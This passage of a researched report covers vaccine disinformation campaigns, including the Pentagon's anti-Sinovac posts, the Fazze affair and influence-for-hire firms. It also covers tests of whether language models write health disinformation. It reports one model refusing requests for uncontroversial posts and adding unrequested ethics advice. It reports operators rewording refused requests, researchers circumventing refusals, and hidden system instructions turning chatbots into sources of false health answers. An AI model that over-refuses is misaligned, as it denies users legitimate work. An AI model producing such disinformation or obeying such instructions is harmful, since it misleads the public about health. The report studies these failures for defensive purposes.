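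US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version from the summer of 2020. It played on religious fear about pork gelatin, which some vaccines contain. Muslims were already debating whether the new vaccines would be haram, or forbidden. In April 2021 one of the command's accounts accused China of hiding pork gelatin in the vaccine it was distributing in Muslim countries. An image aimed at Central Asia showed a Chinese flag as a curtain, with women in hijabs on one side and pigs stuck with syringes on the other. The posts did not mention that the vaccine was made without any pig material, according to Sinovac, or that many Islamic authorities allowed Muslims to take vaccines containing gelatin because they would save lives.

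The evidence tying the accounts to the military is stronger for this second part. Investigators at X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 of the accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, according to an internal company document that Reuters reviewed. X also concluded that the Philippine accounts belonged to a coordinated bot campaign, but that finding does not identify a sponsor. The evidence linking those accounts to the Pentagon is that they match what former officials described.

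### The dengue-vaccine controversy

Filipinos had a recent reason to fear new vaccines. In 2016 their government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first commercially available dengue vaccine. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make a later case of dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. By the time the government suspended the programme, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, and about 370,000 had received all three, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

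Trial data suggested that 80% to 85% of children in the target group had already had dengue, so only a minority of the vaccinated children, roughly 125,000 to 166,000, would be at added risk. The vaccine only partially protected the others, so some of them were bound to catch dengue again. When vaccinated children fell seriously ill or died of dengue, much of the public and the media blamed the vaccine.

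Brazil, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica had also introduced Dengvaxia, but none saw a comparable outcry. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*, a study based on the recollections of Philippine policymakers, cites earlier research that attributed the Philippine outcry to politics, since a new government had taken office and its predecessor faced corruption allegations. The study adds that television, newspapers and social media also helped polarise people.

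The dengue vaccine scare also damaged confidence in other vaccines. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the highest confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Vaccination rates fell steeply after the scare, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found that confidence had partly recovered by 2019 but not to its 2015 level. Filipinos were therefore still regaining their trust in vaccines when the Pentagon's campaign reached them.

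Lulu Bravo, who directs the Philippine Foundation for Vaccination, attributed broad scepticism about vaccines to the dengue vaccine scare, and Reuters concludes that the campaign exploited those fears. None of the posts Reuters quotes mentions dengue, but the scare probably made any warning about a new vaccine easier to believe.

People are still filing court cases over Dengvaxia, although no valid published study has shown that the vaccine caused excess deaths, according to *Latest science on Dengvaxia*, a physician's newspaper column (Lo, 2026). Arab News' *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (2026) describes a wave of misinformation during a campaign that vaccinated more than seven million Filipinos this year. In one case, people online blamed a vaccine for a child's illness despite medical evidence to the contrary.

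### How the campaign came to light

Facebook was the first to notice the campaign. In the summer of 2020, its executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, and that these broke Facebook's rules and spread misinformation about COVID-19. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, saying it needed many of them for counterterrorism. It also promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID-19, but the campaign continued into 2021.

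Shortly after President Biden's inauguration in January 2021, Facebook's executives then met the White House's new National Security Council over Zoom. A senior official who learned of the posts about pigs told Reuters, "I was shocked", because the administration was trying to promote vaccination. By that spring the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Reuters still found anti-vaccine posts through April and other deceptive messages about COVID-19 into the summer, and could not establish why they continued.

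An internal review in late 2021 uncovered the anti-vaccine operation, along with other political messaging that a senior defence official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military purpose. The review intensified after Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study of pro-Western fake accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Its chapter on Central Asia describes accounts that praised American aid and attacked Russia, and a few that attacked China over its treatment of Muslims, but mentions no posts about vaccines. The Washington Post reported on the Pentagon's review a month later but did not learn about the anti-vaccine messages, so the public did not hear of them for almost two more years.

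The Pentagon's audit criticised GDIT for "sloppy tradecraft", meaning that the contractor had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. The audit also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, which may help explain how the campaign continued after the promise to Facebook. The Pentagon has since withdrawn the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats in the country concerned. The new policy also restricts messages aimed at a whole population, but it does not end covert influence operations.

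The Reuters investigation prompted an inquiry by the Philippine Senate. At a hearing on 25 June 2024, Senator Imee Marcos, who chaired the inquiry, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical" and questioned whether it was legal. A foreign ministry official told the senators that Manila had asked for an explanation but had not yet received a formal answer. Interaksyon's *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024) also reports the testimony of Rosario Vergeire, a senior health official. Her colleagues, who had to persuade Filipinos to get vaccinated, had noticed the disinformation during the pandemic and found it alarming, but they thought it was "random" rather than an organised campaign. Facebook had known about the fake accounts since 2020, and the White House since early 2021.

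The Pentagon's reply to the Philippine government is dated the same day as the hearing. Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman, described it on a podcast that July, before either government had released it. Reuters then reviewed a copy and confirmed its contents with another source. In the reply, the Pentagon conceded that it had made "some missteps in our Covid related messaging", called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said its messages about vaccines had ended in August 2021.

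The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Pete Nguyen, acknowledged that the department had distributed content about Sinovac's safety and efficacy. But he said an initial review had found that the US military was not responsible for the "troubling" Philippine posts that Reuters had cited. Both statements could be true if a contractor wrote the posts, or if the military ran a similar campaign through other accounts. Nguyen would not say whether contractors or other partners had run the accounts Reuters cited, and he declined to discuss Central Asia and the Middle East.

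### The contractor's later work

GDIT stayed in this business. In February 2024 it announced a $493 million task order from US Special Operations Command. Reuters describes the work as clandestine influence services, whereas GDIT mentions only "technical and mission support services". The contract has an initial term of one year, with options for four more.

In April 2026 The Intercept (2026) identified two news websites, in Arabic and Farsi, that shared features with older sites from a military psychological operations programme. DiResta (2026), who co-wrote *Unheard Voice*, extended the list to seven in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*. Google's public advertising records show that GDIT paid to promote all seven sites, one of which publishes in Tagalog among other languages. DiResta cautions that the payments do not prove who commissions or edits the sites.

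The operators now seem to buy an audience instead of using fake Filipino accounts, as the 2020 campaign did. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, and views fell almost to zero whenever the apparent advertising stopped. The content is also more accurate. DiResta examined 42 articles from the site aimed at Latin America, which mostly covered China, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of stories and from placing facts side by side to suggest connections the reporting did not support. She describes coverage of Iran, China, Russia and space, but nothing about vaccines, so there is no sign that the campaign against Sinovac has resumed. Still, a future campaign that used this method could reach far more people than the fake accounts did, and much of its content might be true.

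### Did it cost lives?

Public health experts told Reuters that the campaign had endangered lives, but Reuters could not determine how many people had seen the posts or whether anyone had died because of them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and almost 24,000 had died of COVID-19. Duterte was so frustrated that he threatened to jail people who refused vaccination. The low vaccination rate seems to be the strongest evidence for the experts' view, but it has other explanations.

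Supply is the most important factor. The national vaccination drive had begun only on 1 March, according to *Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines*. *COVID-19 vaccination implementation in six lower- and middle-income countries* (Tupps, Curry and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with officials who had run vaccination programmes. They described shortages in all six countries, including the Philippines, especially early on. Ordinary Filipinos described the same problem in *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* (Amit, Pepito and colleagues, 2022), which is based on interviews with 35 people in July and August 2021. One man's brother had priority because of a medical condition, but there were no doses left for him, and a grandmother who wanted the vaccine could not stand in the queue.

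Coverage then rose quickly. Amit and colleagues put the fully vaccinated share at 30% by mid-September 2021, and even if the true figure was half that, it was a steep rise from less than 2% in June. By July 2022 it had reached 65.6%, according to *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and confidence in the Philippines and Malaysia*. Duterte's threats and a new wave of infections may have changed some minds, but coverage could hardly have risen so far if most unvaccinated people in June had been firmly opposed to vaccination. Shortages and a slow rollout were probably the main constraint on vaccination at the time of the 2.1 million figure.

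Some people were also hesitant to get vaccinated, and some of that hesitancy was about Sinovac in particular. One woman in the study by Amit and colleagues registered for vaccination three times and turned up only when she was sure she would get a different brand. A man explained that Sinovac had not published its results at first and that the health department itself had said the vaccine was not for health workers. Another woman refused all vaccines because her daughter had felt unwell after Dengvaxia. These reasons did not come from fake accounts, though such accounts may have reinforced them. The sample is too small and varied to show how common each reason was.

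The campaign's own audience looks small compared with that of an announcement from the health department. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. *Unheard Voice* covered some of the same military-linked accounts, though not the Philippine operation, and the average tweet in its data received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. As in Burkina Faso, however, these counts leave out anything people shared in private chats.

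If the campaign killed people, it most plausibly did so by delaying vaccination. Sinovac was the main vaccine in the Philippines for about a year, until American vaccines became more widely available in early 2022, so anyone who turned it down to wait for a better one could have gone unprotected for months. If the posts persuaded even a small share of people to wait, some of them may have died as a result, but the effect would have been too small to stand out in national figures. Detecting it would require comparing similar groups who did and did not see the posts, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Vaccine refusal cannot explain any deaths before March 2021, because no vaccine was available in the Philippines until then, but posts that called Chinese masks and tests fake could have done harm earlier.

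Even less is known about Central Asia and the Middle East. Uzbekistan, one of the countries the pork messages targeted, still distributed tens of millions of doses of Chinese vaccines. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory note that few people in Central Asia use Twitter (now X), where the company found the 150 accounts. The military also posted on Facebook and Instagram, but there is no public count of how many people saw those posts.

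## What part do commercial firms play?

Some firms run campaigns under contract to a government, as General Dynamics IT did for the Pentagon. Others sell influence operations to any client who will pay, which is known as influence-for-hire. Still others need no political client, because distrust of vaccines and doctors helps them sell supplements, alternative cures or advertising space. One company can do more than one of these. Fazze, the marketing agency that tried to turn influencers against Western vaccines in 2021, had an anonymous client and belonged to a business network that sold dubious supplements. It is still unknown whether Fazze was also working for the Russian state.

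### Fazze's offer

In May 2021 Fazze emailed Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, and offered to pay him to publicise leaked figures on vaccine deaths. The figures supposedly showed that the death rate after Pfizer's vaccine was almost three times the rate after AstraZeneca's. Léo Grasset, who makes science videos in France, received a similar offer of 2,000 euros, according to Haynes and Carmichael's *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot* (2021). Fazze said its client wished to remain anonymous.

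Both men pretended to be interested so that the agency would send them more. Meduza's *Act like you have the passion* (2021) quotes the instructions Grasset received, which were in clumsy English. He was to avoid the word "advertising" and present the material "as your own independent view". Hidden sponsorship is illegal in France and Germany and breaks YouTube's rules. When Grasset pointed this out, the agency stopped replying.

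Fazze also wanted him to link to an article in *Le Monde* about data stolen from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator. The article was genuine but contained nothing about vaccine deaths, so the link would have made the figures appear to come from the leak. But Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes a 12-page document containing the table, which the operation claimed hackers had taken from AstraZeneca. Nobody has established how Fazze got the document.

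Like the reports of deaths in Norway and Spain, the table lacked context. It counted anyone who had died some time after vaccination, whatever the cause. More people in the listed countries had received Pfizer's vaccine than the other vaccines, so one would expect more deaths among its recipients. The vaccines had also gone to different age groups, in countries with different death rates.

Fazze laundered the figures much as the KGB did the *Patriot* letter, but in days instead of years. On 14 May it posted three articles on Medium, Reddit and a third site within about 90 minutes. Five days later more articles appeared, citing the first three as their source, and fake Facebook accounts shared the links in health and news groups.

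Drotschmann and Grasset then published the emails on Twitter. Journalists traced Fazze to AdNow, a digital marketing company registered in Russia and Britain, and all the articles except the one in *Le Monde* disappeared. At least four other influencers in France and Germany said they had also refused. Ben Nimmo, who had left Graphika for Facebook, said Fazze had assumed that influencers "wouldn't do any of their own homework, but two did", according to The Moscow Times' *Facebook Closes Russia-Based Coronavirus Disinformation Laundromat* (2021).

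Two others may have accepted. Everson Zoio, a Brazilian prankster with more than three million followers on Instagram, and Ashkar Techy, an Indian YouTuber who usually jokes about cars and dating, both posted videos containing Fazze's claims and links. Both had promoted things for the agency before. They deleted the videos after Daniel Laufer, a German journalist, contacted them, and did not answer his questions.

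Facebook's investigators also found that in an earlier part of the campaign, in November and December 2020, Fazze had used fake accounts, many of them posing as Indians, to attack AstraZeneca's vaccine. Their memes, often built on scenes from the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, suggested that the vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The claim distorted the fact that the vaccine was derived from a chimpanzee virus. In one week of December the operation's hashtags appeared in about 10,000 Instagram posts. Its posts there attracted about 1,000 likes in total, perhaps partly because many of them put Portuguese hashtags on memes in Hindi.

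In July 2021 Facebook banned Fazze and removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts. About 24,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Facebook concluded that the campaign had failed to build an audience and that only the paid influencers attracted even limited attention. That conclusion seems right for Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't cover people who watched Techy's video on YouTube.

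### The unknown client

The evidence that the client was Russian is circumstantial. Fazze's numbers are almost identical to a table that the official Sputnik V account had tweeted on 23 April 2021. Meduza's *You damn, dirty apes* (2021) points out that the ape memes closely resemble images from a Russian state television programme of September 2020. Each wave also came while governments were deciding whether to authorise the vaccine under attack. These included the governments of India and Brazil, where Russia wanted to sell its own vaccine.

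The agency's owners had political connections too. RFE/RL's *Meet The Murky Russian Network Behind An Anti-Pfizer Disinformation Drive In Europe* identifies Yulia Serebryanskaya as the owner of AdNow's Russian unit until 2018. By her own account, she had worked on election campaigns for Dmitry Medvedev and Vladimir Putin and run political advertising for the ruling party, United Russia.

None of this proves that the state was the client. Anyone could have copied a public tweet or a television broadcast, and Serebryanskaya's party work was years old. RFE/RL found no evidence that Russian officials were involved or of a link to the state fund behind Sputnik V. A former employee told Meduza that he had mostly offered foreign bloggers deals to promote food supplements and online games, for about $340 a month. Ewan Tolladay, a director of AdNow's British arm, told the BBC that he had not known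 about the contract and could not say who the client was. The Russian embassy in London denied any interest in undermining vaccination. The best guess is that the client wanted Sputnik V to sell, but a government agency, a distributor or a wealthy supporter could all have wanted that.

### What AI has added to the market

Fazze needed staff to write to bloggers, prepare articles and run accounts in languages they evidently did not know. Firms can now give much of this work to a language model. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, describes two commercial operations that did so in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Both concerned politics rather than vaccines.

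Anthropic linked one operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census figures, election data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on tensions over race, religion and royalty. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". For the site, the operators had the model rewrite Malaysian journalism, which they published under invented names. They also published articles from Russian and Chinese state media there with the source removed. In addition, they produced fake intelligence dossiers containing accusations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

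Claude refused some of these requests, but the operators reworded them and kept building. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they won it. One request was for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account. This request does not show that the prime minister or the government paid for the service.

The other operation belonged to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. It ran about 70 fake news outlets, each with its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts that commented on their stories. The outlets published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM used Claude to write some from scratch and to rewrite others from real reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic infers that LKM changed sides according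 to who was paying. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which helped to expose the network.

Anthropic placed both operations in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. The material appeared on more than one site or platform, but there was no sign that real communities had taken it up. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that it stopped misuse of its product early, and it cannot directly see what happens to text after it leaves Claude. Still, its finding that thousands of articles attracted little attention is consistent with what Facebook found about Fazze.

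Most of these tools would work just as well in a campaign against a vaccine. A system that can slant a report about a mineral deal can do the same with one about a side effect, and 70 fake newsrooms could supply the seemingly independent sources that Fazze had to create one article at a time. The focus on religion could also work, since the Pentagon's posts about pork gelatin had already used religious fear against a vaccine. The voter records would be less useful because they don't show who is undecided about vaccination.

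Fazze was exposed because Drotschmann and Grasset recognised the claims as false and distrusted a client who would not give a name. A language model would also have corrected Fazze's mismatched hashtags and broken English, but better writing would not have solved either of those problems. Fake accounts, unlike influencers, cannot go to the press, but Fazze's attracted hardly any likes, whereas the influencers it tried to hire already had large audiences. AI has made campaigns easier to produce, but these firms still had to find an audience.

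In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence operations. Alethea benefits from concern about disinformation, but Eib's view fits the Anthropic cases, in which advertising and technology companies had started selling influence operations too.

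### Chinese contractors

China has a large domestic market in which private firms supply tools and services for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) traces this market to the Communist Party's belief that controlling online discussion required technology on a scale that party and state bodies could not provide themselves. A firm that tries to influence foreign opinion may therefore already have years of experience at home.

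OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a probable example in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It banned a group of accounts whose users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users had ChatGPT produce comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them while posing as Americans, alongside links to genuine news stories. They also used ChatGPT to write code for managing accounts and to polish reports on their own work. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a stake in the argument, but it could see what the users had typed, which few outside investigators can. The same report covers a second group that attacked US tariffs, but OpenAI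 could not establish who employed those users.

Much more material is available on GoLaxy, a Beijing company that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, set up in 2010. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a collection of files in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and Brett Benson, also at Vanderbilt, made their findings public that August, and the university released nearly 400 pages in September.

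According to a New York Times article copied in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly offers to collect data and analyse opinion, but in the documents it claims to be able to change opinion for the Chinese government. It says its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can address individual social media users. Axios adds that GoLaxy used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to create fake personas that adapt their messages to the audience. GoLaxy allegedly deployed personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. These targets are political, and none of the published accounts cited above describes a campaign against vaccines.

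GoLaxy has denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. GoLaxy's relationship with the state is also uncertain. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write only that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military, and Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what its system could do. The profile of a member of Congress does not show that anyone used it.

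### Selling cures

A supplement seller can profit from vaccine doubt without caring whether anyone skips a vaccine. Frightening stories attract readers who distrust conventional medicine, and some of them will buy an alternative. The "content polluters" that Broniatowski and colleagues studied on Twitter probably also used anti-vaccine messages as bait.

Many sellers rely on affiliate marketing, in which a company pays other people, usually by commission, to bring in customers. The affiliates write or place the advertisements, so the manufacturer can distance itself from their claims. The Social Science Research Council's *Clickbait Cures* summarises an investigation of 390 health products advertised on Facebook and Google to people across the EU. The advertisements made unfounded claims that the products could cure diabetes or psoriasis, or control dangerous heart conditions. Health authorities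 had flagged 20% of the products. Although the claims were about chronic disease rather than vaccines, they appeal to the same hope of avoiding ordinary medicine.

RFE/RL describes the network around AdNow, a company related to Fazze, as known for selling dubious supplements and spreading malware. Another of Serebryanskaya's companies, 2WTrade, marketed health and beauty products. This business gave Fazze a ready list of bloggers who had already taken money for promotions, and it may also have led the staff to see the attack on Pfizer as another paid promotion.

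AdNow kept operating after the scandal, although Tolladay had said he was closing its British arm. Ernst (2024) reports in *Investigation shows Russian money channeled to Romanian media and conspiracy theorists* that, according to Romanian tax documents obtained by the investigative site Snoop, AdNow paid at least €2 million between 2016 and 2024 to Romanian media and influencers who promoted conspiracy theories and far-right content. The recipients included television stations' websites. In one month of late 2024, advertisements for natural treatments and online scams appeared more than 440 million times on Romanian websites and social media.

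€2 million over nine years averages about €220,000 a year, shared among all the recipients. That is little for a television station but could keep a lone blogger in business. Romania Insider (2024), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports about the same sum and calls it advertising revenue, which is what AdNow's payments would be for the publishers. The figure can't be used to estimate the profits from vaccine doubt, because it doesn't measure how much the sellers of the treatments earned or how much of the publishers' income depended on stories about vaccines.

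The payments suggest how advertising might support disinformation without anyone ordering a particular message. A website that earns money from each visitor has a reason to keep publishing whatever attracts visitors, including vaccine scares. According to Ernst, many of the false vaccine stories were later repeated by Călin Georgescu, the little-known candidate who won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. The stories may have come back because they were popular, regardless of who first paid for them.

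### Hidden clients and inflated results

Investigators can often trace fake accounts to a firm through its domain registrations, shared servers or staff profiles. They usually need a contract, a bank transfer or a witness to identify the firm's client, and private companies have no duty to publish their contracts or payments. Facebook noted that hiring a firm lets the person who benefits hide their involvement. A government can also truthfully deny hiring the firm if an ally or a state-owned company placed the order.

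A sponsor is also harder to identify when a firm has several clients. Investigators often infer the sponsor from whose interests the messages serve, but LKM's sites supported opposing sides in different countries. Anthropic saw signs that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who that was and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. Investigators can also be too quick to blame a state. AdNow's Russian owners make the Kremlin an obvious suspect, but Russian marketing companies have private customers too.

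The client may know little about what it has bought. An agency that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to report success, and it can fake the numbers. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that recorded likes and views for each target, in one case in the millions, and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. A client who saw only the total could not tell how much of it came from real people. Fazze could have misled its client without lying, by reporting 10,000 posts in a week and leaving out that most of them had no likes.

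## What does generative AI make cheaper, and do safeguards prevent it?

Generative AI lowers the cost of almost everything a campaign writes, draws or translates. It helps much less with building the accounts, audiences and reputations needed to spread that material. Developers train their models to refuse requests for health disinformation, but in tests some models refuse consistently and others rarely do, so a sponsor can choose one that complies.

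### The work of a campaign, task by task

A language model can help a campaign choose whom to address by sorting thousands of public comments according to the worry they express, or by combining census and election data, as the operators of the Malaysian platform did. The sponsor then doesn't need a team of analysts, but the result depends on the quality of the data. A foreign sponsor that learns young mothers in a certain town are worried also still needs a way to reach them.

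The clearest saving is in writing. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of how propagandists might use language models, points out that the models produce long articles in seconds. Campaigns without them may take risky shortcuts or hire real people, and either can expose the campaign.

A sponsor using generative AI may still have to supply the lie. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four older models write misleading stories about health, elections and three other subjects. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, then picked out the stories that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of these and judged 114 to be true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The checkers often disagreed about whether a story was true or merely unverifiable, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, a request for something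 misleading evidently often yields a plausible story with nothing false in it. Earlier campaigns were driven by specific inventions that somebody had to think of, such as Fort Detrick or Fazze's table of deaths.

Clumsy translation used to reveal that a campaign was foreign, as with the English of the Russian trolls and the pro-Chinese network. A current model would not make such mistakes, so a sponsor no longer needs a native speaker to avoid sounding foreign. Fluent text can still fail to address what a community cares about.

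Image generators save the cost of designers and actors. That saving matters less because a real photograph with a false caption costs nothing. The account that imitated the Associated Press in 2020 used only an old picture of body bags from Indonesia.

Software can easily keep a fake persona consistent, which is tedious for people. A model that receives an invented nurse's biography with every request will rarely contradict details such as how many children she has. But investigators seldom catch fake personas through their life stories. X traced the Pentagon's accounts through technical data, and Graphika linked the pro-Chinese ones by their behaviour. Better text doesn't change those signals, and it doesn't give the nurse colleagues who know her or followers who have trusted her for years.

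The biggest change may be in replying to people, because a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at a time and an employee only a few. CyberScoop's summary of the 2023 study lists one-on-one chatbot conversations with targets among the uses the researchers expected. But somebody has to start talking to the bot first, and an account that nobody follows gets few replies.

Models can also read the response to a campaign, sort the comments and suggest which message to repeat. This speeds up the work, but even an accurate count of likes would not show whether anyone had missed a vaccination.

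### Tests of health disinformation

In an early demonstration in 2023, health professionals with no special knowledge of evading safeguards used one public language model to write 102 blog posts against vaccines and about vaping in 65 minutes (Menz, Modi and colleagues, 2024, *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*). The posts were short, averaging about 170 words and totalling just over 17,000. They addressed groups such as young parents, pregnant women and people with chronic illnesses, and included invented testimonials from patients and doctors. Other tools made 20 realistic images in under two minutes. The exercise showed how fast the tools were, but not whether readers would believe the results.

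It also tested only one model. In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) compared four models through five chatbots in September 2023. They asked each chatbot 40 times for a blog post claiming either that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard wrote 37, and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, wrote 36. All but two of these 113 posts were unique, though several shared passages or titles. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot refused every request, including 80 further attempts on each to get around the refusal.

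When the researchers tried again twelve weeks later, Copilot wrote the posts without any special effort from them. They could not tell whether Microsoft had changed it deliberately. In this second round they also asked for posts claiming that vaccines cause autism. Copilot wrote them, and ChatGPT did so after an attempt to circumvent its safeguards, while Claude 2, Llama 2 and Google's newer Gemini Pro refused. Llama 2 had readily written falsehoods about sunscreen, so developers may have guarded against the most notorious vaccine myth better than against less familiar falsehoods. That would leave a gap for a sponsor with a new claim about a new vaccine. The researchers reported their findings to the companies whose tools had written the posts in September, and none confirmed receipt.

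A campaign could also build a chatbot that misinforms people who ask it questions. Companies that add a language model to their website can give it standing instructions that visitors do not see. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that had been instructed to answer health questions falsely in a scientific tone. Each model was asked ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation, including claims that vaccines cause autism. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 cases out of 20. According to the University of South Australia (2025), the team also found publicly available chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store already producing health disinformation. The set of questions is small, but 20 false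 answers out of 20 from each of four models are unlikely to be due to chance.

In late November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues repeated the BMJ comparison with newer chatbots (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). They sent each of six chatbots 90 requests on six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism. Thirty of the requests asked openly for disinformation, and the other 60 disguised their purpose. They counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

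| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation from 30 open requests | Disinformation from 60 disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |

ChatGPT had improved greatly since 2023, but Copilot did worse than in its first test. Gemini is the most instructive case, because it would have seemed safe to anyone who tested it only with open requests. The models are now a year old and all the requests were in English, so the table shows that safeguards vary between companies more reliably than it shows which chatbot is safe today.

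A model can write an article promoting a vaccine myth and still reject that myth when a user asks about it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested eleven vaccination myths on several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, at their default settings. Every model rejected every myth, even when the user posed as a convinced believer.

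*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models more broadly. The researchers collected claims about politics in general from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, left out any that a fact-check had found true, and asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting the rest. They counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim or made it worse. In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied 44.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 63.8%.

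These figures look much worse for OpenAI than its clean record on health, but the tests differ. Quelle and colleagues never told the models that a claim was false, and many state-media claims are slanted or unverifiable rather than plainly wrong. A request for a post about a political accusation resembles what campaign staff and columnists ask for every day. Because its requests look ordinary, this test is probably the better guide to how models would respond to a state operator. The plainest of the four kinds of request succeeded most often, so an operator would not have needed any skill.

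Some models made the claims worse. In more than 60% of their responses, Mistral's three models added details or consequences that the original claim lacked. In one example, a model inserted an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons". GPT-5.6 Sol never added such material, and in about a third of cases it removed most of the claim's harmful content.

Stricter models also comply less often with requests from honest users. Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of these requests, partly because it added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, whereas the GPT-5.6 models complied with at least 95%. This difference would affect a health department that wants a hundred versions of a vaccination reminder.

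### Three layers of protection, and who can remove them

Developers can add three kinds of safeguards. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests. They, or the company whose chatbot uses the model, can add filters, which are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. They can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many requests and ban the customers responsible.

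Outsiders usually can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal comes from the model or from a filter added by the company running it, but Menz and colleagues could distinguish the two in their 2023 comparison. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran GPT-4, yet in September only Copilot refused, so Microsoft had probably added a filter. Claude 2 refused on two different companies' websites, and one of those websites readily produced disinformation when it ran Llama 2, so the refusals came from Claude 2 itself. Filters are easy to add and just as easy to remove, and Microsoft may have removed Copilot's within twelve weeks.

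Companies choose what their filters block. Quelle and colleagues made 200 requests to the Chinese model Kimi K3 about well-documented criticisms of China, and its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of them before the model could answer. DeepSeek's V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the uncontroversial facts but only 18% of the criticisms of China. Part of the caution that some Chinese models show towards propaganda is therefore censorship, which would not prevent disinformation about vaccines.

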